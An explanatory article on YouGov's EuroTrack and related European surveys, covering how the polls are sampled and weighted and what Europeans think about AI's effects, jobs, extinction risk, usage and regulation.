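# YouGov EuroTrack on AI risk and regulation in Europe

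## What is EuroTrack, and which AI questions has it carried?

EuroTrack is a recurring political opinion survey that the British polling company YouGov runs online. It covers adults in Britain, France, Germany, Denmark, Spain and Italy, and it covered Sweden until spring 2025. Its regular questions concern governments, national leaders and the European Union (EU). Artificial intelligence (AI) has been an occasional subject at most. A long set of AI questions very probably ran in the August 2025 round, but YouGov published the answers as an international study, without the EuroTrack name. YouGov's figures on whether people in EU countries want AI regulated come from another survey, the European Political Monthly, which began in autumn 2025 and covers several of the same countries.

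### Samples, panels and weighting

YouGov runs EuroTrack about once a month. In recent years it has interviewed 2,000 or more adults in Britain and in Germany, and about 1,000 in each of the other countries. YouGov's *Eurotrack Survey Results* (2024) for February cover 9,435 people in seven countries, and its *Eurotrack Survey Results* (2025) for August cover 8,548 people in six.

| | February 2024 | April 2025 | August 2025 |
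|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,186 | 2,001 | 2,192 |
| France | 1,039 | 1,028 | 1,002 |
| Germany | 2,151 | 2,318 | 2,316 |
| Denmark | 1,001 | 1,003 | 947 |
| Sweden | 1,007 | 1,004 | none |
| Spain | 1,041 | 1,055 | 1,056 |
| Italy | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,035 |
| Fieldwork | 6–21 February | 4–17 April | 13–28 August |

Sweden's last EuroTrack wave was in either April or May 2025. The April column, from YouGov's *Eurotrack Survey Results* (2025) for that month, includes Swedes interviewed between 8 and 17 April. YouGov's *Brexit* topic page describes a EuroTrack survey from June as a poll of adults in six European countries, which no longer included Sweden.

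The fieldwork dates in the table cover the whole wave, and each country has its own dates within that span. In August 2025, YouGov finished interviewing in Germany on the 18th and did all its British interviews on the 25th and 26th, so it was never interviewing in all six countries on the same day.

The seven-country design dates from October 2021 or earlier, since YouGov's *Eurotrack Survey Results* (2021) includes a wave from that month. Parts of the series look older. What UK Thinks' *If there was a referendum on Spain’s membership of the EU*, a page in a polling archive, lists 101 polls each for France and Germany, going back to early 2012. Its Spanish and Italian series start in April 2022, although YouGov was already interviewing in both countries in autumn 2021.

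Respondents come from an online panel of people who have signed up to take surveys and who earn points for doing so. A December 2025 copy of YouGov's *Brexit* page puts the company's panel at more than 29 million registered members in over 55 markets. The British part of the June 2025 wave had an online panel sample of 2,029 people aged 18 and older, according to What Scotland Thinks (2025), another polling archive.

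The people who answer never match the country exactly, so YouGov weights them: it counts some respondents as more than one person and others as less. The EuroTrack toplines (tables of each country's overall percentages, with no breakdown by age, sex or party) do not let a reader see this happening, because the weights average out to one and the weighted and actual totals come out the same. A table with breakdowns does. In YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025) for Germany, only 23 of the 1,001 respondents were aged 18 to 24, and YouGov counted them as 40. Dividing the weighted number by the actual one gives the average weight in a group:

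- 18 to 24: 40 ÷ 23 ≈ 1.74
- 55 to 64: 215 ÷ 239 ≈ 0.90
- 65 and over: 264 ÷ 281 ≈ 0.94

In that table, 74% of the youngest group said they understood a great deal about what AI is. Weighting raises the contribution of those answers to the German total from about 1.7 percentage points to about 3. The table also shows adjustments by region and party, with 152 Social Democrat voters counting as 129 and 218 people in eastern Germany as 194.

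Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster measures and has a target for. If people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age, region and party, weighting does not remove that difference. This could matter a good deal for a question about how often people use AI, though it may matter little for one about Donald Trump.

### Regular questions and added modules

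The toplines from February 2024, April, July and August 2025, and March 2026 all include the same two questions: whether people approve of their government's record, and how they would vote in a referendum on EU membership. In August 2025, approval ranged from 10% in France to 33% in Denmark, and the share who would vote to remain in or join the EU ranged from 43% in Italy to 73% in Denmark. Since 2025 the toplines have also included ratings of the national leader and of Trump.

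YouGov adds larger, rotating blocks of questions to this core. Most of the February 2024 and August 2025 toplines cover opinions of other countries, from Japan to Iran. The block in April 2025, and again in YouGov's *Eurotrack Survey Results* (2025) for July, covered optimism about the EU's future, trust in its institutions, and whether members should give it more powers. YouGov's *Survey Results* (2026) for March cover household finances, the economy and how well the government is handling issues such as health and crime, shown alongside answers from the previous December. The blocks seem to return about every three months.

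None of these five toplines has a question on AI. The March 2026 wave asked people to pick the two most important issues facing their country, but AI was not among the thirteen issues listed, and no more than 4% in any country chose "something else".

AI questions would have to come in through a module, a set of questions on one subject that YouGov adds to a wave and often publishes apart from the topline, with its own table and article. The June 2025 wave had at least two modules. YouGov lists one on the women's European football championship and another on Britain rejoining the EU, both under the EuroTrack name. The archive dates fit this arrangement. For Spain, What UK Thinks lists the latest poll in the regular EU membership series as ending on 27 June 2025, and three questions that YouGov had asked only once as having fieldwork on 26 and 27 June. For France, Germany and Italy, the dates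 of the one-off questions also match those YouGov gives for the June wave.

### The AI questions of August 2025

In August 2025 YouGov surveyed nine countries about AI. Its article on the results, *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*, calls this an international study and does not mention EuroTrack. The link is hard to spot because the article groups the countries by language, placing Britain with Australia, Canada and the United States instead of with the other five EuroTrack countries. However, four pieces of evidence link the European part of the study to EuroTrack.

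The first sign that the data came from EuroTrack is the set of countries. *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI*, a YouGov research paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues that reuses the data, lists the European countries in a footnote as the UK, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Denmark. EuroTrack covered the same six after Sweden left, but the match alone proves little because YouGov often polls in all of them.

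Fieldwork for the European part of the AI study also ran from 13 to 28 August, the same dates as the EuroTrack wave. In EuroTrack, the first date is when fieldwork began in Italy and the last is when it ended in France, so a separate survey would be unlikely to match both.

The sample sizes are much stronger evidence. The AI study had 2,192 respondents in Britain, 1,002 in France, 2,316 in Germany, 947 in Denmark, 1,056 in Spain and 1,035 in Italy. YouGov's August topline has the same six numbers. Sample sizes change with every wave. The British sample was 2,006 in July and, according to YouGov's *Eurotrack Survey Results* (2025) for September, 2,245 a month after the AI study. The Danish figure is especially distinctive because Danish samples in the other waves from 2024 to 2026 nearly always reach 1,000. Two unrelated surveys would be very unlikely to have identical sample sizes in all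 six countries.

Finally, there is the precedent of June, when YouGov took one wave and published parts of it as separate studies.

By far the most likely explanation is that the same people answered the EuroTrack and AI questions in August 2025, but this is an inference, because YouGov does not name EuroTrack in its article or the research paper. The other three countries were not part of the wave. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a US sample of 1,128 adult citizens, interviewed between 14 and 16 August.

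Anyone who repeats this check should take the August sample sizes from the August topline itself, because YouGov does not always update the previous-wave column in its EuroTrack tables. The September table labels that column August, but the British sample it gives, 2,029, is the figure What Scotland Thinks records for June. The August table has a similar error in its answers. Its May figures for opinions of Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, are identical in all six countries to its July figures for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister.

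The AI module was a long one. According to YouGov, it covered:

- people's overall attitude to AI (positive, negative or neither)
- whether its benefits will outweigh its drawbacks
- whether it will create more jobs than it destroys
- how worried people are for their current job, if they have one, and for their future career
- what effect it has had so far in 17 areas, among them healthcare, transport, dating, job security and the news media
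- how often people use it in their private lives and, if they work or study, for that
- which items on a list, "robots and/or AI" being one, are the likeliest causes of human extinction, with up to three choices

In the American questionnaire, people answering the question on benefits and drawbacks could say that either side "greatly" or "somewhat" outweighed the other, that the two were about equal, or that they did not know. YouGov reported no question on regulation from the August study.

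The only EuroTrack AI questions found are from the August 2025 wave, with none from 2023, 2024 or 2026. This is weak evidence that there were no others, because YouGov publishes so many results that some could easily be missed. The December 2025 copy of its Brexit page gives a total of 4,341 sets of survey results.

### Surveys that resemble EuroTrack

YouGov changed EuroTrack's label in late 2025, which makes later waves harder to find. YouGov's *Eurotrack Survey Results* (2025) for October still have the name at the top, but the December table is headed only *Survey Results* (2025), although its file name contains "Eurotrack". YouGov's *Survey results* index lists a "European Tracker" for March 2026. This is the same series, since the file is again called "Eurotrack", the six countries are the same, and it reprints the July 2025 ratings of Netanyahu, with their fieldwork dates, for comparison.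 YouGov's *Survey Results* (2026) for May show that the series was still running that month, with 2,095 respondents in Britain and 2,353 in Germany.

The European Political Monthly is the survey most likely to be confused with EuroTrack. Its first AI report, YouGov's *European Political Monthly*, covers France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain, four of which are also EuroTrack countries. The two surveys are separate operations. EuroTrack interviewed 2,188 Germans between 12 and 15 September 2025, and the European Political Monthly interviewed 1,001 between 23 September and 1 October. The list of countries no longer reliably distinguishes them, because the European Political Monthly has since run in Denmark and Britain as well. English and colleagues combine the European Political Monthly's September and December 2025 waves with the August study in a single paper,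 so a figure from that paper may come from either survey.

YouGov also runs consumer surveys across many markets. YouGov's *Trust or trepidation* (2025) draws on one that covered 15 markets, from Sweden to Indonesia, between 16 December 2024 and 2 January 2025. YouGov's *More than half of global public now worried about AI replacing jobs* includes results for China, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Spain, France, Germany, Sweden and Denmark. A reader who saw only the five European results could easily mistake them for EuroTrack data.

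YouGov frequently runs single-question, Britain-only polls. On 19 February 2026, 4,668 adults answered one of these, *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence (AI), which of the following* (2026).

Other organisations pay for questions too. The YouGov index lists a survey on AI for Control AI, which campaigns on the technology's risks. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes an eight-country study of more than 11,000 adults, led by Florian Stoeckel, for which YouGov did the fieldwork. YouGov may also include some client questions in its own regular surveys, because the file name of its *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026) for January points to the campaign People vs Big Tech.

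| Survey | Where and how many | AI questions | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroTrack | Six countries, seven until spring 2025; over 2,000 in Britain and Germany, about 1,000 elsewhere | August 2025 module on attitudes, jobs, effects and use | "Eurotrack" or "European Tracker" in the title or file name; the AI module has neither |
| European Political Monthly | Seven EU countries in the first AI report, others since; about 1,000 in most | Regulation, social and economic effects, use | Its name is in the heading |
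| Multi-market consumer surveys | Many markets on several continents | Jobs, media, generative AI | Markets in Asia and the Gulf; often "consumers" instead of "adults" |
| Britain-only polls | Adults in Britain; 4,668 in February 2026 | Often a single question | "GB adults" |
| Client polls | Whatever the client orders | The client's choice | Usually the client's name in the title |

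## How do Europeans judge AI's effects and risks, and how many use it?

In the August 2025 study, opinion of AI ranged from favourable in Spain to unfavourable in Britain. The most common view in every country was that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, but few workers were worried about their own jobs. More than half of adults in each country said they used AI in their private lives at least occasionally. The study's European respondents were very probably that month's EuroTrack sample.

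### Overall feeling, benefits and drawbacks

YouGov asked how positive or negative people felt about AI "in general" on a five-point scale, and between 33% and 40% in each of the nine countries chose the neutral middle. In Spain, 37% felt positive and 21% negative, while in Britain 25% felt positive and nearly four in ten negative. Ecommerce Germany's *AI in Germany*, a trade site's report on the German results, gives 34% positive, 28% negative and 36% neutral.

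These answers look stable. YouGov asked different people the same question in the European Political Monthly that autumn. The answers were 37% positive and 20% negative in Spain, according to English and colleagues, and 31% positive and 29% negative in Germany, according to YouGov's table.

The next question was about "the benefits of AI for society" rather than for respondents personally. English and colleagues combine the answers "greatly outweigh" and "somewhat outweigh" on each side. The last column below is 100 minus the total for both sides.

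| | Benefits outweigh drawbacks | Drawbacks outweigh benefits | Difference | About equal or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 49% | 18% | +31 | 33% |
| Denmark | 42% | 14% | +28 | 44% |
| Italy | 36% | 22% | +14 | 42% |
| Germany | 35% | 24% | +11 | 41% |
| France | 31% | 27% | +4 | 42% |
| Britain | 28% | 31% | −3 | 41% |

The French and British differences are small enough to be sampling error, so both publics are best described as evenly split. In the other four countries the lead for benefits is real, but the adults who see more benefits are never a majority. Except in Spain, at least 41% took neither side. In Germany, 30% said benefits and drawbacks were about equal, which leaves about 11% who did not know.

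People in France and Germany were more pessimistic about AI in an earlier survey. In October 2023, Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the British government published before its AI summit that year. In France, Germany and the UK, the largest group thought AI had more risks than benefits, while in Italy the largest group thought the opposite. Opinion may have improved over the next two years, but the word "risks" may also make people think of worse things than "drawbacks" does. These two explanations can't be separated because the surveys used different pollsters and questions.

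### Jobs in general and one's own job

YouGov also asked whether AI would create more jobs than it destroys, destroy more than it creates, or leave the number about the same. Across the countries surveyed, 45–66% of people expected a net loss, 6–14% a net gain and 11–23% little change. Britain tied for the highest share expecting a net loss, at 66%, while Germany's share was 57%. The lowest share, 45%, is probably Denmark's, because Ecommerce Germany describes Denmark as the only country with a less pessimistic outlook.

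People in work were much less worried about their own jobs. Across the nine countries, 16–27% were worried about AI's effect on their current job and only 3–9% were "very worried", while 67–80% were not worried. The last group combines those who answered "not very worried" and "not at all", so some may have had mild doubts. In the American questionnaire, only people in work were asked about their current job, while everyone who had not retired was asked about future careers. Worry about future careers was somewhat higher, at 21–28% in the five continental countries and 33–36% in Britain and the other English-speaking countries. Among continental 18 to 29-year-olds it was 23–38%.

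People can consistently expect AI to cut jobs overall while feeling safe in their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine in ten workers would be right to feel safe. The same gap appears in other surveys. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review by the American think tank Brookings, notes that more people worry about overall employment than about their own livelihoods.

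But the size of the gap depends on the question. In the August study, 78% of German workers were unconcerned about their current job, and only 22% of Germans worried about their future career. MIA's *Third of German residents fear losing job to AI, dpa survey reveals* (2025) reports another YouGov poll in Germany that month, for the news agency dpa, in which 34% of 2,175 eligible voters were worried about losing their job because of AI and 62% were not. The dpa poll was about losing a job, whereas the August study was about AI's "impact" on a job, which could be good or bad. That may explain some of the difference, and so may differences in who answered. A claim that a fifth or a third of Germans fear for their jobs should therefore include the question they were asked.

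### Seventeen areas of life

For the longest question in the module, YouGov listed 17 areas and asked whether AI "has had" a positive impact, a negative impact or no real impact on each. YouGov mostly reports the answers as net scores, the percentage answering positive minus the percentage answering negative. For example, 12% of Americans thought AI had been good for job security and 58% thought it had been bad, which gives a net score of −46. The subtraction leaves out the 14% who saw no real impact and the 16% who did not know.

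The table gives the range across all nine countries for the areas on which YouGov and English and colleagues published scores.

| Area | Lowest to highest net score | Countries that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of daily life | +17 to +52 | |
| Healthcare and medicine | +21 to +50 | |
| Ease of day-to-day work | +15 to +50 | |
| Transport | +8 to +43 | Germany +43; all others +26 or lower |
| Fighting crime | +2 to +39 | Germany +39; all others +14 or lower |
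| Creative culture | −25 to +30 | Britain −25, Italy +17, Spain +30 |
| Running of government | −27 to +7 | Britain and France −20, Spain 0, Denmark +7 |
| Job security | −56 to +10 | Britain −56, Italy +6, Spain +10 |
| News and media, democracy, peace and security, dating, oldest generations | Negative everywhere | |

People tended to see AI's effects as positive in practical areas and negative in politics and relations between people. The contrast was sharpest in Germany. Germans were far more positive than the other nationalities surveyed about AI's effects on transport and crime, and 61% thought it had been good for healthcare, but 51% thought it had been bad for news and the media. That share was 57% in Britain, 47% in France, 43% in Denmark and 42% in Italy.

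Some scores are negative even though many respondents saw no real effect or did not know. On democracy, 21% of Danes thought AI had done damage and 32% did not know. No country had more than 16% who saw a positive effect, so at least three in ten Danes must have answered that AI had made no real difference. Denmark's negative score therefore does not mean that Danes in general think AI is harming their democracy.

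The countries rank in the same order on AI's overall effect in the European Political Monthly. In September 2025, YouGov found that 50% of Spaniards saw a positive effect on society and 30–31% saw a negative one. In France the figures were 31% and 44%. France was also the only one of the seven countries where more people expected AI to harm European economic growth (36%) than to help it (22%).

### Why do Italy and Spain score AI positively on job security?

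In Italy and Spain, more people thought AI had improved job security than thought it had damaged it, yet the most common view in both countries was that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates.

The wording of the two questions explains some of the conflict. One is about how AI has affected job security so far, and the other is about how it will affect the number of jobs. It may also be that hardly anyone gave both answers. If 55% of Spaniards expected job losses, the other 45% could have given all the positive answers on job security, provided that many of those who expected losses answered "no real impact" or "don't know".

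But YouGov asked both questions in all nine countries, and only Italy and Spain had positive scores. General enthusiasm for AI does not explain the difference either. Danes were more likely than Italians to think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and they seem to have been the least pessimistic about job numbers, but YouGov does not list Denmark as having a positive score.

Translation could explain why these two countries differ from the rest. The American questionnaire lists the item only as "Job security", without explanation. The nearest literal Spanish phrase, *seguridad laboral*, often means safety at work, and the Italian *sicurezza sul lavoro* means exactly that. Respondents who thought the question was about accidents might well rate AI favourably, because machines can take over dangerous tasks. YouGov's English-language reports do not include the Spanish or Italian wording,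 so this is a conjecture, but it fits the pattern better than the other explanations.

Other Spanish surveys give mixed evidence. CIS's *El 92,7% de los españoles cree que empresas y organizaciones deben informar* (2025), a release from Spain's public polling institute, reports that 56.2% agreed AI may bring the labour market more harm than benefit. The subject of that question was clear, and the result roughly matches what the job-loss question would suggest, though people tend to agree with statements read to them. But Fundación BBVA (2026), the research foundation of a Spanish bank, found that most Spaniards expect AI to enhance and complement people's work instead of replacing them. Someone with that view could sincerely believe that AI makes jobs more secure. Until YouGov publishes the translated questions, the +6 and +10 are poor evidence that Italians and Spaniards feel AI has made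 their jobs safer.

### Human extinction

YouGov also asked which dangers were the "most likely to cause human extinction", and let people choose up to three from a list of eleven, or add another. The list included zombies and an alien invasion alongside serious risks. In the American questionnaire, this question came before any on AI, so the rest of the module could not have prompted people to think about AI.

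Between 9% and 16% in each country chose "robots / artificial intelligence", and 53–65% chose nuclear war. According to English and colleagues, the nine-country averages were:

- nuclear war: 61%
- climate change: 40%
- a pandemic: 30%
- the bees dying out: 14%
- robots or AI: 13%

YouGov (2023) reports that 5% of Britons chose AI when asked this question in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% some fifteen months later, after the release of ChatGPT and a public warning about extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. AI was the only danger on the list whose share rose over those fifteen months. The British figure for August 2025 was somewhere in the 9–16% range, so the 2023 rise did not continue, even though far more people were using AI by then. The share may have fallen or only levelled off, because a figure of 16% would be too close to 17% to tell apart.

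English and colleagues infer from AI's 13% average that the public seems "unlikely to consider it an existential threat". This goes further than the answers support, because they show how people rank the dangers but not how seriously they take each one. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to end humanity would still leave it out if they thought nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic were each slightly more likely to do so.

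This objection only partly holds, because many people did not use all three choices. The American percentages, leaving out "don't know", add up to 208, and 90% of respondents gave an answer, so they named an average of about 2.3 dangers each. Many of them could have added AI without dropping another danger, but did not. The low figure does show that AI is not among the first dangers people think of when asked about extinction.

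An open question gives a similar result. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports a survey in which the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down three likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years. It estimates that 9% of the public would name AI, about half the share that picked it from YouGov's list in 2023. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people find the idea plausible only once they see it, or feel silly raising it themselves.

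Questions about AI alone produce much higher figures. In the same survey where 17% of Britons picked AI as a likely cause of extinction, 64% wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points from a year earlier and 37 from 2016. In its nine-country survey, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked people whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. In nearly all nine countries, more than half were worried about humans losing control of AI. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 29% of them "very concerned".

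These higher figures, by contrast, may overstate concern. It is easy to agree that preventing extinction should be a priority, or to be "somewhat concerned" about something a pollster has just described, and a "threat to humanity" need not mean extinction. No question required respondents to estimate a probability. The August answers support the conclusion that Europeans put AI well behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as a cause of extinction, but not that they dismiss the danger.

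### How many people use AI?

In August 2025, 54–71% of adults in each country said they ever used AI for leisure or personal reasons, and 11–19% did so daily. YouGov gives the same range, 54–71%, for work or study, with 13–22% using it daily. But a month later, in the European Political Monthly, only 29–49% said they ever used AI at work.

The August figure for AI use at work covers workers and students, while the September figure covers all adults, including pensioners, so the lower September figure does not mean that use collapsed in a month. Both surveys asked all adults about personal use, and those ranges are close, at 54–71% in August and from just under half to 64% in September. The surveys also covered different sets of countries, but that affects both kinds of use. Only the work figures differ widely, as one would expect if the difference came from who was asked.

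In YouGov's full table for Germany, 34% of adults used AI for work, counting everyone from those who used it several times a day to those who used it less than once a week. Another 19% answered "not applicable", and excluding them raises the share to about 42% (34 ÷ 81). The remaining group still includes many retired people, because 54% of Germans aged 65 and over answered "never" and only 35% "not applicable". Limiting the calculation to ages 25 to 54, when most people work, raises the figure again.

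| Germans included | Share who ever use AI for work |
|---|---|
| All adults | 34% |
| All adults except "not applicable" | 42% |
| Ages 25 to 54 | 49% |
| Ages 25 to 54 except "not applicable" | 54% |

The same survey answers therefore give 34% or 54%, and 54% reaches the low end of the August range. The match is only approximate because the August question also covered study and the last row excludes older workers.

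Regular use is less common. English and colleagues, using the European Political Monthly, report that 43% of Dutch adults and 41% of Spaniards used AI at least weekly for personal reasons, compared with 35% in both Italy and Romania, about a quarter in France and 23% in Britain. The figure in the German table is 33%. Weekly use for work, also measured among all adults, was 33% in the Netherlands, 29% in Spain, 22% in Germany and 20% in Britain.

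AI use varied more by age than by nationality. In Spain, 70% of 18 to 24-year-olds used AI weekly in their private lives, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over. Men used it more than women, by 46% to 36% in Spain and 32% to 21% in France.

The British results on education are harder to trust. English and colleagues put weekly use for either work or personal purposes at 24% among people with degrees and 25% among those without, but at 33% among Britons as a whole. A national figure cannot be higher than the figures for both groups that make it up, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong or describe something else. The same caution applies to their statistical model, in which a degree lowers the chance of weekly use by about 12 percentage points once age, employment and other traits are held constant.

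All these figures depend on what people recognise as AI. Some respondents may count the AI answers that appear above search results, while others may count only a chatbot they deliberately opened. When YouGov asked UK adults in December 2025 about the past twelve months, 34% said they used AI tools frequently, 25% occasionally and 37% not at all. "Frequently" had no fixed meaning in that question, so the 34% cannot be compared with a weekly or daily figure. The levels of use will also have dated quickly. English and colleagues report that ChatGPT alone grew from over 500 million weekly users in March 2025 to 810 million in November.

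## Do Europeans want AI regulated even if that slows it down?

In all eight European countries where YouGov is known to have asked, a majority wanted AI regulated even if that slows it down, ranging from 55% in Romania to 79% in Britain. These figures come from YouGov surveys other than EuroTrack, mainly the European Political Monthly. There is no known EuroTrack module on AI regulation. A 2023 YouGov poll for the campaign group Control AI also found large majorities for regulating AI developers, but its questions, as Control AI reports them, didn't mention any drawback of regulation.

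### The trade-off question

YouGov asked this question in seven EU countries in late September 2025, in the first AI survey of the European Political Monthly. Respondents chose which of two statements came closer to their view, or answered "don't know". One statement prioritized governments putting "effective regulations in place", even if that slowed AI development. The other prioritized letting new technology such as AI develop freely, even if that left the industry "less regulated".

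YouGov contrasted the results with the position of European leaders at the AI summit in Paris that February, who had called for less regulation and more investment. The public heavily favoured regulation, even if it slowed AI down.

| | Effective regulation | Free development | Don't know | Regulation, as a share of those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
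| Spain | 73% | 16% | 11% | 82% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 22% | 76% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 26% | 73% |

The British and Spanish "don't know" figures are 100 minus the percentages for the two options, so rounding could move them by a point. France, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland fall between Germany and Spain, with 59–73% for regulation and 11–19% for free development.

English and colleagues don't give a date for the British result they report. The British interviews are probably from the December 2025 wave, because the September wave covered only the seven EU countries. English and colleagues also report 76% support for regulation in Australia and 71% in the United States.

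YouGov repeated the question in Britain on 19 February 2026, with a much larger sample of 4,668 adults. YouGov's *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the results as 79%, 8% and 13%. If these are in the same order as in 2025, 79% chose regulation, 8% chose free development and 13% answered "don't know". This is a safe inference because the figures almost exactly match the earlier 78%, 8% and 14%. British opinion had not measurably changed.

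Much of the difference between countries comes from how many people answered "don't know". Support for regulation is 18 points higher in Spain than in Romania, but only 9 points higher when those answers are excluded.

"Don't know" answers also affect the comparison between men and women. In Germany, 62% of men and 56% of women chose regulation, but 30% of women answered "don't know", compared with 14% of men. Among those who chose a side, 81% of women and 72% of men chose regulation. YouGov's Romanian table shows a similar pattern, with 77% of women and 70% of men.

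Younger adults were less keen on regulation in both countries. Those aged 18 to 34 favoured it by 52% to 26% in Germany and by 48% to 23% in Romania.

### Do people want rules because they dislike AI?

Of the seven countries, Spain is one of the two most favourable towards AI, and it also has the highest support for regulation. In the European Political Monthly, 20% of Spaniards felt negative about AI and 73% chose regulation. Even if everyone who felt negative chose regulation, another 53% of Spaniards chose it without feeling negative. The same calculation gives minimums of 37% in Romania and 30% in Germany.

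Romanians are about as positive about AI as Spaniards but support regulation the least, so enthusiasm for AI does not reliably go with wanting rules. Britons are the least positive about AI of these countries and the most in favour of regulating it. Dislike of AI may well add to support for regulation, but a country can have majority support without it.

Party allegiance also seems to influence support for regulation. In Germany, 76% of Green voters chose regulation, compared with 52% of voters for the far-right AfD. Yet Green voters were more positive than negative about AI, by 36% to 22%, while AfD voters leaned slightly negative. In Romania, 74% of voters for the liberal USR chose regulation, compared with 54% of voters for the nationalist AUR, even though USR voters were more likely to think AI is good for society. Each group had only 100 to 175 respondents, so the figures are imprecise,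 but gaps of 20 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance.

These voters also disagree about regulation in other areas. In Romania, 34% of AUR voters thought EU rules for social media companies were too tight, compared with 8% of USR voters. Answers about AI regulation may depend as much on people's views of regulation in general, and of the people who write it, as on their views of AI.

### What the question can and cannot show

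The question's main strength is that YouGov included a drawback in each statement, so respondents could not simply agree with whatever they read first. Respondents still favoured regulation by nearly three to one in Romania and nearly ten to one in Britain. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* also reports majority support for closely regulating AI firms even if that slows development.

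Some respondents, however, may welcome slower development, so choosing regulation would be no sacrifice for them. In Germany, 42% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. The Spanish result is better evidence that people will accept a sacrifice, because half of Spaniards thought AI's impact on society was positive.

The word "effective" also makes regulation more appealing, because it assumes that the rules would work. Respondents who liked the idea of rules but expected governments to write bad ones had no option that matched their view. Neither did those who thought clear rules would speed up development by making people trust the technology. Some of these respondents may have answered "don't know".

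YouGov did not name a particular rule, so supporters of regulation could have been thinking of safety tests for the most powerful models, labels on AI-generated pictures or a ban on facial recognition. *What does the public think about AI*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also warns that AI is itself "a varied and shifting concept". The statement did not specify whether the EU or national governments should do the regulating, or whether the delay would last months or decades. Respondents who accept slower development may not accept higher prices, fewer jobs or greater dependence on American companies.

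Responses can depend a good deal on which downside a question mentions. English and colleagues report another question, on whether to enforce rules on large technology companies even at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, or to soften the approach and improve relations with him. Romanians favored enforcement by only 43% to 29%. Germans favored it by 64% to 11%, a wider lead than regulation had in the AI question.

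In January 2026 YouGov asked people in five countries to weigh the EU's online safety and privacy laws against its relationship with the United States. In Germany 70% put protecting safety and privacy first, compared with 64% in Spain, whereas Spain had the higher figure on AI regulation.

In France, support for regulation differed by 20 points between two similar questions. The French backed enforcement against technology companies by 53% to 17% even if it displeased Trump, but put online safety and privacy ahead of relations with the United States by 73% to 13%. Events between the surveys may explain part of the difference. The questionnaire may also explain part of it, because in January YouGov told respondents before asking that the European Commission had fined the social network X for breaking EU law. "Safety online" is also more appealing than enforcement. Regulation led in all these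 comparisons, so the direction of opinion looks solid, but the size of the majority depends on the exact question.

In 2024 the EU had adopted its AI Act, a broad law covering many uses of AI, but YouGov did not ask whether existing AI law was enough. A German who was content with the Act and one who wanted it to be much stricter could both have chosen "effective regulations".

In the same survey, YouGov asked about existing EU rules on social media. In Germany, 42% called them too relaxed, 25% about right and 7% too tight. In Romania, the figures were 27%, 27% and 18%. In both countries, far fewer people called those rules too relaxed than wanted AI regulated. Because the question was about social media, the answers don't show how many people want stricter AI law, but they do show that supporting regulation is different from wanting more of it.

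English and colleagues overlook this difference when they conclude that people want "more regulation" of AI. Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz (2025) do the same in *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations*, a news report on the September results.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, came closer to asking about existing law. In April 2025 it surveyed 6,961 people in Denmark, the Netherlands and four countries outside Europe, and concluded that citizens did not want AI regulation weakened. This does not show that they wanted stricter rules.

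### The Control AI poll of 2023

The 2023 poll concerned a much more specific dispute. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and by November 2023 the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states were in final negotiations over it. Bareis (2023) describes how the talks stalled on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy refused tighter regulation of foundation models. These are large, general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on which other companies build products. The Parliament and Spain, which was negotiating for the member states, had proposed stricter rules for the most powerful of these models.

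Control AI wanted the Act to cover foundation models, and it commissioned YouGov to poll the three countries resisting this and Spain. YouGov interviewed adults online between 21 and 28 November 2023: 1,095 in France, 1,136 in Germany, 1,052 in Italy and 1,110 in Spain. According to Control AI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023), in each of the four countries:

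- over 80% thought the Act should hold the creators of AI models wholly or partly responsible for harm the models cause
- no more than 6% thought only the distributors should be legally responsible
- over two-thirds, including 78% of Spaniards, wanted creators to have to prove that their foundation models are safe
- over two-thirds, including 76% of Spaniards, thought governments should have the power to disable powerful AI systems that become dangerous
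- between 63% (France) and 68% (Germany) thought companies should have to register training runs, the computing work that produces a model, for powerful AI
- over 60% did not trust technology chief executives to act in the public's interest on AI

Control AI's release paraphrases the questions, which makes the answers harder to judge. It does not say how YouGov explained "foundation models" or "training runs" to people who may never have heard of either. It also does not mention any drawbacks that YouGov presented to them, such as higher costs for European start-ups. A power to disable AI that has already become dangerous is particularly easy to support when the question mentions no drawbacks.

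The finding on responsibility is the most useful, because respondents could blame distributors instead and hardly anyone did. It was also directly relevant to the negotiations. Control AI used it to argue that French politicians and AI companies were out of step with the public in wanting the Act to regulate only the products built on foundation models. But the figure of over 80% combines people who held creators wholly responsible with people who would share responsibility between creators and others, so it shows that few wanted to absolve creators but not how many held them solely responsible.

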